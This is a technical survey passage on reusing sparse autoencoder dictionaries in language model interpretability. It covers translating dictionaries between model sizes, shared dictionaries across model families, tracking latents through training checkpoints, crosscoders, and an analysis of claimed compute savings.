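Layers of one model share the same residual stream coordinates, but different models may not. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B can't take an activation from Gemma 2 9B as input, because the 2B model's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates and the 9B model's has 3,584. Chen and colleagues solved this mismatch with a pair of affine maps between residual streams.

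Call the small model $A$ and the large one $B$. One map goes down from $B$ to $A$ and the other goes up:

$$x_A \approx P_{\downarrow}\,x_B + b_{\downarrow}, \qquad x_B \approx P_{\uparrow}\,x_A + b_{\uparrow}$$

Chen and colleagues trained both maps on the two models' activations for the same web text. The training loss was the squared error of each map, plus a penalty if mapping an activation from either model to the other and back did not return the original. They chose a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer in the large model whose activations correlated best with those of the chosen layer.

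To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, one can map an activation down, apply the dictionary and map the reconstruction back up. Both maps are affine, so they can be absorbed into the dictionary's weights. In the notation used earlier,

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}\,b_{\downarrow} + b_{enc}$$

$$W'_{dec} = P_{\uparrow}W_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = P_{\uparrow}\,b_{dec} + b_{\uparrow}$$

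The result is an ordinary dictionary for the large model, with the same latents in the same order.

Every new decoder direction is $P_{\uparrow}$ times an old one, so for the Gemma pair the new directions all lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. The dictionary can't explain variation outside that subspace, however many latents it has. The encoder is limited too, because $P_{\downarrow}$ discards at least 1,280 dimensions before any latent can respond.

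Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The last column shows how much the large model's loss rises when its activations are mapped into the small model's space and back without a dictionary.

| Small and large model | FVU, small | FVU, large | Splice loss, small | Splice loss, large | Maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
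| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The frozen dictionary translated from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B leaves 42 percent of the larger model's variance unexplained, compared with 21 percent for the original dictionary on the 2B model. The dictionary therefore does worse on the new model, but without a score for a dictionary trained on Gemma 2 9B, we can't tell how far it falls short of one trained there.

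Chen and colleagues call the limit on dimensions a partial explanation, and the last column suggests it accounts for only a small part of the splice loss. The maps alone are subject to the same limit, yet they add only 0.15 to the loss in Pythia, compared with 2.16 with the dictionary included. In GPT-2 the difference is proportionally even larger.

The training of the maps may explain this, though the explanation is untested. Each map has to undo the other, so the downward map can store details of the large model in directions that the small model hardly uses, and the upward map can recover them from there. Reconstructing those directions would do little to reduce the training loss of a dictionary trained on the small model, so the dictionary would discard the details.

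The translated dictionary is more useful as a warm start. In Pythia-160M, training from the translated weights reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less compute than training from random weights. This saving accounts for the compute used for the maps. The decoder directions also turned less during training, which suggests that many started close to their final directions. Results were similar in GPT-2 medium.

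A warm start reaches a given quality sooner, but it may not end with a better dictionary, because its advantage should shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of error against compute and found that error fell more slowly with added compute after a warm start than from random weights. The exponent was 0.14 compared with 0.16 in Pythia, and 0.10 compared with 0.15 in GPT-2. For small dictionaries, the maps can take more compute than they save.

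The warm start also passes on the old dictionary's faults. Latents that never activated in the small model tended to stay inactive in the large one. Chen and colleagues trained without the extra loss term that normally revives such latents, and they think adding it would help.

### Which concepts survive translation

To find out what kind of latent transfers well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure. A sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears could become one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a latent structural if it was active in every version, and semantic otherwise. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They measured how well each latent's contribution to the next-token prediction correlated between the two models.

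In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic latents mostly transferred either well or badly, with fewer in between. The researchers suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary would not contain.

Their experiments with steering vectors, directions added to the residual stream to change behaviour, show that the maps can work much better for some vectors than for others. They took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language, mapped them to Gemma 2 9B and used them there. The mapped German vector produced German in 83 percent of answers, compared with 85 percent for a vector made on the larger model. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 percent.

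Languages that were more common in a sample of the web text used to train the maps tended to transfer better. But the vectors made on the larger model are not a reliable standard, because the French vector made there worked in only 9 percent of answers, while the translated French vector worked in 69 percent.

Chen and colleagues also fitted maps between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. The translated vectors for following formatting instructions were generally weak. They suspect the cause is the chat markers, which did not appear in the text used to train the maps. Anyone translating a dictionary for use on conversations should probably include formatted conversations in the training text.

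### One shared space for several models

Each affine map connects one pair of models, and all of Chen and colleagues' pairs came from the same family. Two methods from 2026 connect models from several families at once, so a latent can keep the same number and label in all of them.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its activations into this space and another that maps them back. Two small networks, shared by all models, process the vectors on the way in and out. The researchers trained the system on four models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, using each model's middle-layer activations on the same text. Then they froze the system and added OLMo-2-7B by training only that model's two adapters.

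One TopK dictionary, trained on the shared vectors of the first four models, had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. This was also true for OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary.

The cost shows up in splice loss:

| Model | Shared dictionary | Model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 |
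| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.128 |

Kim and colleagues report that the shared dictionary keeps 94 to 99 percent of the usefulness of the separate ones. The lower end of that scale is set by zeroing the activation, so the measure is as lenient as loss recovered. The shared dictionary's splice losses are 2.3 to 5.7 times those of the separate dictionaries.

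The shared dictionary's FVU measures how well it rebuilds the shared vector, so it doesn't count the part of the activation that the adapter has already discarded. OLMo had the lowest FVU of all the models, at 0.106, but mapping its normalised activations into the shared space and back, without any dictionary, preserved only 73 percent of their variance.

The same limit on dimensions explains this. OLMo's stream has 4,096 coordinates, and the normalisation gives all directions roughly equal variance, so a space with 3,072 dimensions can hold at most about 75 percent of the variance. Qwen3-14B has 5,120 coordinates, which gives a limit of 60 percent, and the measured figure was 59 percent. The missing directions may matter little for predictions, since the same round trip raised OLMo's loss by only 0.043, but they could still contain concepts that someone wants to study.

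Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate model and Llama-3.2-3B, then tested whether a mapped activation could be matched to its own text among 4,096. The matches were correct at least 98 percent of the time for four candidates, but less than 5 percent of the time for five others, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The researchers excluded these five, so the good results apply to models already known to match.

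*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) shared less between models and got closer to the quality of separate dictionaries. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and only the list of latents is shared. For each piece of text, the method scales the models' latent activations to equal length, adds them, and uses the 128 latents with the highest totals for every model. In half of the training steps, it selects the latents using only one random model's activations, so that the dictionary also works when only that model is running. Training also requires each model's latent activations to reconstruct the other models' activations, which pushes each latent towards the same meaning in every model.

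On four base models with about 1 billion parameters each, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues describe this as keeping 96.6 percent of the explained variance. The unexplained share rose from 16.9 to 19.7 percent, which is 17 percent more error. For Gemma 3, the error rose by 36 percent.

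A model can be added later by training a new encoder and decoder to work with the latents that the original models select. Models added this way reached about 98 percent of the variance explained by their own separate dictionaries. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B reached 100.6 percent, but its base version had been among the original four models. A simpler method, linearly mapping the new model's activations into an original model's stream, reached only 67 to 69 percent in the two cases tested.

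Ognev and colleagues call this adapting a model to a frozen dictionary. All the weights that process the new model's activations are new and have to be trained, so this isn't frozen reuse in the sense used here. The researcher mainly saves labelling work.

How much labelling a shared dictionary saves depends on how many of its labels are good. An automated test gave a clear label to only 10.6 percent of latent-model pairs, similar to the 4 to 10 percent for separate dictionaries. Labels that were clear in at least one model usually described the latent well in the others too, but the latents' causal effects agreed less. Scores for how strongly each latent influenced the output in line with its label correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46 between models, compared with about 0.9 for measures of when the latent was active. A shared label is therefore better evidence of what activates a latent than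 of how the latent affects the output.

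## Carrying a dictionary through a model's training checkpoints

Checkpoints of one model need no translation, unlike models of different sizes. To find out when a model acquires a concept, researchers can train a dictionary at many checkpoints and follow individual latents from one to the next. Training that many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and researchers also need a way to match the latents, since latent 500 in one dictionary is normally unrelated to latent 500 in another.

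SAE-Track, the method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, addresses both problems by warm-starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. Only the first dictionary starts from random weights. Each latent keeps the same index across checkpoints, a property called index alignment.

### Small updates and widely spaced checkpoints

The argument for the chain is that training changes a model's activations gradually. The researchers prove this for one step of plain gradient descent. Suppose the gradient is never longer than $G$, and a change in the weights moves an activation by at most $L$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, one step then moves the activation for a given token by at most

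$$\lVert x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)} \rVert \le \eta L G$$

so a small enough learning rate keeps the change below any chosen limit.

Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and SAE-Track uses only every fifth one after step 23,000. Over 5,000 steps, the bound is 5,000 times as large as for one step, so it guarantees very little. Activations probably move much less than the bound allows, because many updates partly cancel, but the proof doesn't show this. Pythia's developers also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so the proof doesn't directly cover even one of their steps.

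The gaps between checkpoints probably matter most early in training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed latents through the training of Pythia-160M and found that most directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. Many of these features barely exist before step 1,000, so the result may partly reflect their absence rather than a rotation. Either way, a dictionary trained at step 512 describes the model at step 1,000 poorly, and SAE-Track covers that gap in a single warm start.

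### The token budget

The worked example is Pythia-410M, which has 154 public checkpoints, numbered 0 to 153, over 143,000 training steps. The schedule in the paper is:

| Checkpoints | Training steps | Dictionaries | Tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 5 to 32 | 16 to 22,000 | 28 | 15 million | 420 million |
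| 33 to 148, every fifth | 23,000 to 138,000 | 24 | 15 million | 360 million |
| All | | 57 | | 1.1 billion |

Training each of the 57 dictionaries on 300 million tokens would take 17.1 billion tokens, 15.5 times as many as the schedule uses. The schedule seems to omit the final checkpoint, 153, by accident. It uses a Python range that ends at 153, which excludes 153 itself, but the paper's charts include a dictionary for that checkpoint. Adding it brings the total to 58 dictionaries and 1.115 billion tokens, compared with 17.4 billion if each were trained on 300 million.

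Chaining reduces total training only when someone wants dictionaries for many checkpoints. When the researchers trained a dictionary from scratch on the final checkpoint, the chained one reached similar explained variance and L0 much sooner. But the chained dictionary had already trained on 1.1 billion tokens from earlier checkpoints, so for the final checkpoint alone, starting from scratch would take less training overall.

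The budget also doesn't increase where the model changes fastest. The dictionaries for steps 1,000 and 138,000 each get 15 million tokens.

### What happens to the latents

The researchers examined 256 randomly chosen latents by reading the text that activated each one most at different checkpoints. Some latents respond to a single token, such as "century", and others to a concept, such as user authentication, which covers both "authentication" and "getRole()".

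Many single-token latents kept their meaning throughout, which the researchers call "maintaining". In "shifting", a latent came to represent a different token or a broader concept. In "grouping", a latent that at first responded to unrelated text gradually came to represent one token or concept. Single-token latents were common even before training began, while concept latents formed more slowly.

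A latent can also become more specific over training. Latent 20242 at layer 4 first responded to the word "firm" in both of its main senses, as in "a firm threat" and "the US firm". By the final checkpoint, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies.

The researchers say consistently tracking all of the earliest latents is not feasible. The latents' activations can merge as the model learns, the checkpoints are too far apart, and two training runs on the same activations can produce different latents. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the chain. The researchers recommend analysing only the checkpoints after such a collapse.

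Early latents might also take up most of the dictionary's capacity, leaving little for new concepts. To test this, the researchers ran the chain in reverse, starting from the final dictionary and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. Concepts still appeared to form gradually, and decoder directions still moved towards their final positions.

This control is weaker than it looks. One of its measures takes the 25 tokens that activate a latent most at the end of training and tracks how similar the model's activations on those tokens become, compared with activations on random tokens. The dictionary only selects the tokens, so the direction of the chain can hardly affect the result. Another measure tracks how close each decoder direction is to its final one. This closeness should rise towards the final checkpoint in any chain of warm starts, because each dictionary starts from its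 neighbour's weights.

A version of the first measure based on latent activations does depend on the chain, and it also gave similar results in both directions. This supports gradual formation as an overall pattern, but it doesn't show whether the two chains have the same latents at a given checkpoint.

### Separate dictionaries matched afterwards

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoided inheritance by training every dictionary from random weights. They used seven checkpoints and four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. To match two consecutive checkpoints, they ran both dictionaries on the same 20,000 tokens and correlated the activations of every cross-dictionary pair of latents. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

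In Pythia-160M, only 51 latents were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, while 2,408 were active at the end of training. Ge and colleagues, using a different method, found that most features persisted for over 60 percent of their checkpoints once they had formed.

Some of this difference probably comes from the matching. As the pruning study found, dictionaries trained on the same model share few latents if they start from different random weights. A latent can therefore lose its match because the next dictionary divided the activations differently, even if the model kept the feature. Matching two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint would show how often this happens.

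The dictionaries also had very little training. For Pythia-160M, the stated settings work out to 256,000 tokens for 49,152 latents, or about five tokens per latent, and an appendix lists half that number of tokens. Stecher and colleagues report that their main pattern held with other random seeds and with more training.

The 51 persistent latents already responded to much the same text at step 1,000 as at the end of training. In one experiment, the researchers replaced these latents' decoder directions in the final dictionaries with those from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. Loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the latents. A label from an early checkpoint can therefore still describe when a latent is active even though its old decoder direction no longer works. The dictionaries were trained separately, which may exaggerate the effect, because matched latents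 from two dictionaries can have different directions even when the model hasn't changed.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder needs neither warm starts nor matching, because it trains on all the checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the crosscoder combines the activations $x^{(t)}$ from every checkpoint $t$ into one set of latent values, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder:

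$$f = \sigma\!\left(\sum_t W_{enc}^{(t)} x^{(t)} + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{dec}^{(t)} f + b_{dec}^{(t)}$$

If a feature is missing at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks the latent's decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero, so the vector's length indicates when the feature forms. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder vector length, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier to detect.

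Features that respond to the previous token formed early, around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a sequence is repeating, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A dictionary trained at step 5,000 and then frozen would probably lack latents for most induction features.

The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as separate dictionaries did, at a similar L0, but they take a lot of compute and memory to train. Running 800 million tokens through 32 checkpoints produces 25.6 billion activations, about 23 times as many as SAE-Track used for its whole chain. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents and about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many weights as the model itself. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

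Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, limited the compute needed by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They used models with about 1 billion parameters and chose checkpoints around sharp changes in grammar scores or middle-layer activations. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The crosscoders mostly had splice losses below 0.2, even at early checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints by measured change could also improve a chain of warm starts, by placing more checkpoints where the activations change fastest.

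Bayazit and colleagues also give an example of a latent that a chain might lose, one that detects "man" as a word or part of a word. Of its total effect on the grammar task across three checkpoints, 52 percent came at 1 billion training tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion. If the feature was also weak in the activations at 4 billion tokens, fine-tuning the dictionary at that checkpoint could have given the latent another meaning before the feature became important again.

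A crosscoder can also miss changes in what a feature responds to. Each latent has one underlying value per token for all checkpoints, although in Ge and colleagues' version a threshold can switch it off at some of them. A single latent therefore can't respond to "firm" in both senses at an early checkpoint and respond more strongly to a new set of words later. The crosscoder would need several latents to represent this change, and a researcher might not realise that they are related.

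### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

The option that takes the least compute is to train one dictionary on the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-160M in *Learning to Read Out*, but they decomposed the unembedding matrix instead of activations. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and converts the last layer's output into a score for every token. The dictionary trained on the final checkpoint's matrix reconstructed that matrix but failed on early ones. This makes backward reuse look doubtful for activations too, but it isn't a direct test, because activations also depend on the text and on all the earlier layers.

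He and colleagues also compared separate dictionaries with a single dictionary spanning 32 checkpoints, all with 8,192 latents. The separate dictionaries explained 73 to 82 percent of the variance with 925 to 1,150 active latents per row, while the single dictionary explained 78 percent with 204. The single dictionary also had three times as many passes through the data, which may account for some of the difference.

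The features a spanning dictionary learns depend on which checkpoints it is trained on. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of latents were strong early in training and then faded. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02 percent followed this pattern.

They also made dictionary weights for checkpoints outside the training set by interpolating between the two nearest ones in it. At eight such checkpoints of Pythia-160M, explained variance was within 1.1 percentage points of its level at the checkpoints used for training. This suggests the matrix changes smoothly later in training. The test began at step 10,000, well after the largest reorganisation, which He and colleagues place between about steps 512 and 1,600.

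In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) decomposed activations at eight checkpoints in each of seven models, using older methods such as singular value decomposition instead of sparse autoencoders. They then learned a map from each checkpoint's components to those of the final checkpoint. The median reconstruction error was about equal to the variance, which is the error that always guessing the mean would give. However, the map was trained to match the relative sizes of the components more than their actual values, and the method discarded many components to keep the result sparse. The large error is therefore weak evidence that the earlier checkpoints lacked the final model's concepts.

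### Old latents and delayed new ones

Index alignment makes it easy to look up what a latent responded to at each checkpoint, but it can give the wrong date for when a concept emerged. As with warm starts between layers, a new concept has to take over an existing latent, and the dictionary is trained only briefly at each checkpoint.

Suppose a concept appears once in 100,000 tokens and a dictionary needs 3,000 examples to learn it. Training on 300 million tokens would provide all 3,000. Each time SAE-Track carries the dictionary to the next checkpoint, it trains on 15 million tokens, which provide only 150 examples, so the dictionary would need 20 checkpoints to reach 3,000. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, that covers 100,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The dictionary's latent for the concept could therefore appear long after the model learned the concept.

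A reverse chain should err in the other direction, because it starts with a latent for the concept and may keep it at checkpoints from before the model learned the concept. If the reverse chain starts from the forward chain's final dictionary, both chains number their latents the same way at the final checkpoint. A researcher could then compare the checkpoints at which each latent takes on its final meaning in the two chains. A large gap between them would be a reason to train a dictionary from scratch at a checkpoint in between.

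## How much compute reuse saves

Claimed savings from reuse range from 30 percent to a factor of 160. They are hard to compare because they are measured variously in tokens, training steps or arithmetic operations, and because some are for a single dictionary and others for a whole set. A simple model of the compute used puts them on a common scale.

### The cost of a set of dictionaries

To make a dictionary, researchers run the language model over a lot of text to collect activations, train the dictionary on those activations, and label its latents. Call the costs of these steps $A$, $T$ and $B$. One run of the language model passes through every layer, so researchers who save the activations pay $A$ only once for all $L$ layers:

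$$\text{total cost} = A + L\,(T + B)$$

For Group-SAE, Ghilardi and colleagues used this model without the labelling term and measured $A$ and $T$ in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Training one dictionary for each of $G$ groups of layers lowers the compute from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$, which saves

$$\Delta(G) = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT} = \frac{(L - G)\,T}{A + LT}$$

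Because $A$ stays the same, the saving is always smaller than $1 - G/L$. Labelling has no fixed part, so reuse saves the full fraction $1 - G/L$ there.

We can estimate $A$ and $T$ from the sizes of the networks. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A dictionary with activation width $n$ and $M$ latents has about $2nM$ weights, so running it takes $4nM$ operations. Training also requires gradients for the decoder weights, the latent activations and the encoder weights, at $2nM$ operations each. It needs no gradient for the input, because the language model doesn't change. Training therefore takes about

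$$4nM + 3 \times 2nM = 10\,nM \text{ operations per token}$$

For the Pythia-160M dictionaries in Group-SAE, $n$ is 768 and $M$ is 12,288, which gives 94 million operations per token for each dictionary. Running the model takes about 208 million per token, including the comparisons between tokens in its attention layers. Over a billion tokens, one model run and 12 dictionaries take 1.34 × 10¹⁸ operations, matching the total Ghilardi and colleagues published. The formula also reproduces their totals for the two larger models, so their savings are probably based on calculated operation counts, not measured running times.

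| Model | Layers | Groups | One dictionary per layer (10¹⁸ operations) | One per group (10¹⁸ operations) | Published saving | Saving with a last-layer dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 48% |

The published savings are slightly too high because the totals for the groups omit the separate dictionary that the last layer still needs. The last column of the table includes it.

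Crosscoders save labelling, because there is only one list of latents to label, but they don't save training compute. Training one for $L$ layers takes about as many operations as training $L$ separate dictionaries with the same number of latents. McDougall and colleagues add that the input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers.

### Fine-tuning one dictionary for Mistral-7B

The largest claimed saving is for the Mistral dictionary that Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one. The fine-tuned dictionary has about 131,000 latents and an activation width of 4,096.

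The dictionary is trained on activations from layer 16 of 32, so collecting them requires running only the first half of the model. That half has about 3.5 billion weights and takes about 7 billion operations per token. Training the dictionary takes 10 × 4,096 × 131,072, or about 5.4 billion, operations per token.

| Step | Operations per token | 800 million tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
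| Running half of Mistral-7B | 7.0 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Training the dictionary | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total | 12.4 × 10⁹ | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The computation in both steps grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning on 160 times fewer tokens takes 160 times fewer operations. Running time probably fell by less, by a factor somewhere between 10 and 160. The fine-tuning used smaller batches, so the number of updates fell only tenfold, and each update has to read and rewrite about a billion weights however few tokens are in the batch.

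Training a single dictionary of this size doesn't take much compute by a large laboratory's standards. Lieberum and colleagues report that training a dictionary with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight Google TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on the original 800 million tokens would take about two and a half hours, not counting the time to collect activations. Training on the 8 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used for each dictionary of this size would take about a day.

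The high compute use comes from training many sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope has several for each place in the model, with different levels of sparsity, and over 2,000 in total. Google DeepMind (2024) said in its release announcement that training them took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

The balance between $A$ and $T$ also changes in a large set of dictionaries. For the single Mistral dictionary, running the language model accounts for more than half of the operations. With a dictionary at all 32 layers, one full run of the model takes 14 billion operations per token and the dictionaries take 172 billion, so the model's share is about 8 percent. Reducing dictionary training can then save much more compute than avoiding runs of the language model.

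### Savings over a whole project

The factor of 160 leaves out the cost of the original dictionary. Suppose a project trains one dictionary in full and adapts it $N$ times, each time for a fraction $f$ of the cost of a full run. Compared with training all $N + 1$ dictionaries from scratch, the project costs

$$\frac{1 + Nf}{1 + N}$$

For the Mistral dictionary, $f$ is 1/160:

| Adaptations | Cost relative to training all from scratch | Overall saving |
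|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 2-fold |
| 10 | 9.7% | 10-fold |
| 100 | 1.6% | 62-fold |
| 160 | 1.2% | 80-fold |

With only one adaptation, the project can save at most half its compute, even if the adaptation takes no compute. This limit applies to Gemma Scope 2, because each size of Gemma 3 has one base model and one chat model. The overall saving reaches half of the advertised ratio when $N = 1/f$, which is 160 adaptations here.

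This calculation assumes that the project needs the original dictionary for its own sake. If a suitable one is already public, each adaptation costs only $f$. If the project would train the original solely as a starting point, the right comparison is between $1 + Nf$ and $N$, and reuse saves compute only when

$$N > \frac{1}{1 - f}$$

At $f = 1/160$, two adaptations are enough. At $f = 0.5$, it takes three.

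The same reasoning explains the savings that Ghilardi and colleagues report for neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M. A warm-started dictionary needed 100 million tokens, a tenth of a full run, but total training steps fell by only 42 percent with forward warm starts and 46 percent with backward warm starts. Each warm start needs a fully trained neighbour, so the method still trains every second layer from scratch. With one adaptation per full run and $f = 0.1$, it uses 1.1/2, or 55 percent, of the compute needed to train every layer from scratch.

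Six full runs use 6 billion tokens and six warm starts use 0.6 billion, for a total of 6.6 billion instead of 12 billion. This saves 45 percent, which is close to the two reported figures, although the paper's appendix doesn't explain the small differences. If each warm start used 500 million tokens, the total would be 9 billion and the saving would be 25 percent.

Even these percentages are too high if we include the cost of running the language model. The model still has to process a billion tokens for the layers trained from scratch. Because the dictionaries in this experiment are small, one such run takes about as many operations as training four of them. The saving in operations is then

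$$\frac{12T - 6.6T}{4T + 12T} \approx 34\%$$

and about 19 percent with the longer warm starts. This assumes that the researchers collect activations once and save them for every layer.

Using each fully trained dictionary as the starting point for both the layer before and the layer after could save more. Four full runs would then be enough for all 12 layers. With 100 million tokens for each of the other eight, the total would be 4.8 billion tokens, a saving of 60 percent. Ghilardi and colleagues tested warm starts in both directions, but they did not build a set this way.

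With training checkpoints, each full run can be followed by many more adaptations. The schedule in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* has 56 warm starts for one full run, which is why its overall token saving reaches 15.5-fold.

### The published savings side by side

| Source and method | Reported saving | What it counts | Compared with | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, fine-tuning for a chat model | 160-fold | Tokens for one dictionary, without the original | A chat dictionary trained on 800 million tokens | 65.4% of variance explained, against 69.4% |
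| Ghilardi and colleagues, neighbouring layers | 42–46% | Training steps for 12 layers | A full run for every layer | Median of 94–95% of the gap to a full run closed after 100 million tokens |
| Ghilardi and colleagues, layer groups | 42.5–53.7% | Operations for a whole set, including the language model | One dictionary per layer | FVU about 0.015 higher |
| Chen and colleagues, translation from a smaller model | 30–50% | Operations for one dictionary and the maps, without the small model's dictionary or collecting activations | Training from random weights | Equal, at about 90% of variance explained |
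| *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, checkpoints | 15.5-fold | Tokens for 57 dictionaries | 300 million tokens for each | Similar explained variance and L0 at the final checkpoint, the only one compared |

The 15.5-fold figure is calculated from the published schedule. The paper itself reports that each later dictionary needs at most a twentieth of the tokens used for the first.

Token counts are a reasonable measure of compute within one row but a poor one between rows, because training on one token takes about 114 times as many operations for the Mistral dictionary as for a Pythia-160M dictionary in the experiment on neighbouring layers.

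The fourth row gives the fairest comparison for a single dictionary, because Chen and colleagues measured the compute each method needed to reach the same explained variance. Kissane and colleagues compared their fine-tuned dictionary with one from the end of a long training run, which had probably passed the fine-tuned dictionary's score well before it finished. If the long run had reached that score, 65.4 percent, after 200 million tokens, for example, the saving at equal quality would be 40-fold.

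This may explain part of the gap between a 160-fold saving and the 1.4- to 2-fold saving that Chen and colleagues found. The rest of the gap is probably real, because a base model and its chat model already share most of their directions, while a translated dictionary starts with a much worse fit.

The saving from translation also depends on whether the small model's dictionary would be trained anyway. In one example, Chen and colleagues estimate 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for a Pythia-70M dictionary, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a Pythia-160M dictionary and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the maps between them. A 30 to 50 percent saving on the larger dictionary would be at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, fewer than the smaller one takes to train, so training the smaller one just to translate it would waste compute. For someone who wants both dictionaries anyway, translation saves 18 to 30 percent of the total, if the 30 to 50 percent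 saving holds for a full run.

These estimates leave out the compute needed to collect activations. Training the maps requires activations from both models on about 92 million tokens. Assuming two operations per weight, collecting them takes roughly five times as many operations as training the maps. This is still only about 6 percent of the operations needed to train the larger dictionary, so it does not cancel the saving.

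The paper's token counts are less reliable. It gives 4 billion tokens for a full dictionary run, but the published operation counts correspond to only about 0.5 billion. The error would not change the relative compute needed for the two dictionaries, and with 4 billion tokens the maps would be an even smaller part of the total.

### Labelling, storage and checking

Labelling latents can use far more tokens than a short fine-tuning run. In the Group-SAE experiments, a language model wrote each description from 20 examples of 32 tokens, or 640 tokens per latent. Labelling all 131,072 latents of the Mistral dictionary this way would mean processing 84 million tokens, about 17 times as many as the fine-tuning used.

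If the labelling model were as large as Mistral, it would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to read the examples. Including these operations in the Mistral comparison brings the totals to 11.1 × 10¹⁸ for the dictionary trained from scratch and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the fine-tuned one, which reduces the saving from 160-fold to about 9-fold. The actual totals would be higher, because these figures leave out finding the examples, writing the descriptions and testing them. Ghilardi and colleagues give the expense as the main reason their test of interpretability was limited.

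Keeping the old labels would avoid most of this relabeling, provided they still apply. A researcher interested in only 1,000 latents could also relabel just those, using 640,000 tokens of examples.

Each Mistral activation takes up 16 kilobytes of disk space in the 32-bit format that Lieberum and colleagues used, so 800 million of them from one layer fill about 13 terabytes. The 5 million for fine-tuning need only 82 gigabytes.

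Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Saving them is therefore worthwhile for training several dictionaries on the same activations, for example with different levels of sparsity. Training on saved activations requires fast disks, since training a single Gemma 2 9B dictionary involves reading more than a gigabyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues say that generating activations during training is better when disk space or speed is limited, or when researchers already know which settings they will use.

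Saved activations are useful for warm starts between layers because the model stays the same, but not for a new chat model or checkpoint, which has to process the text again.

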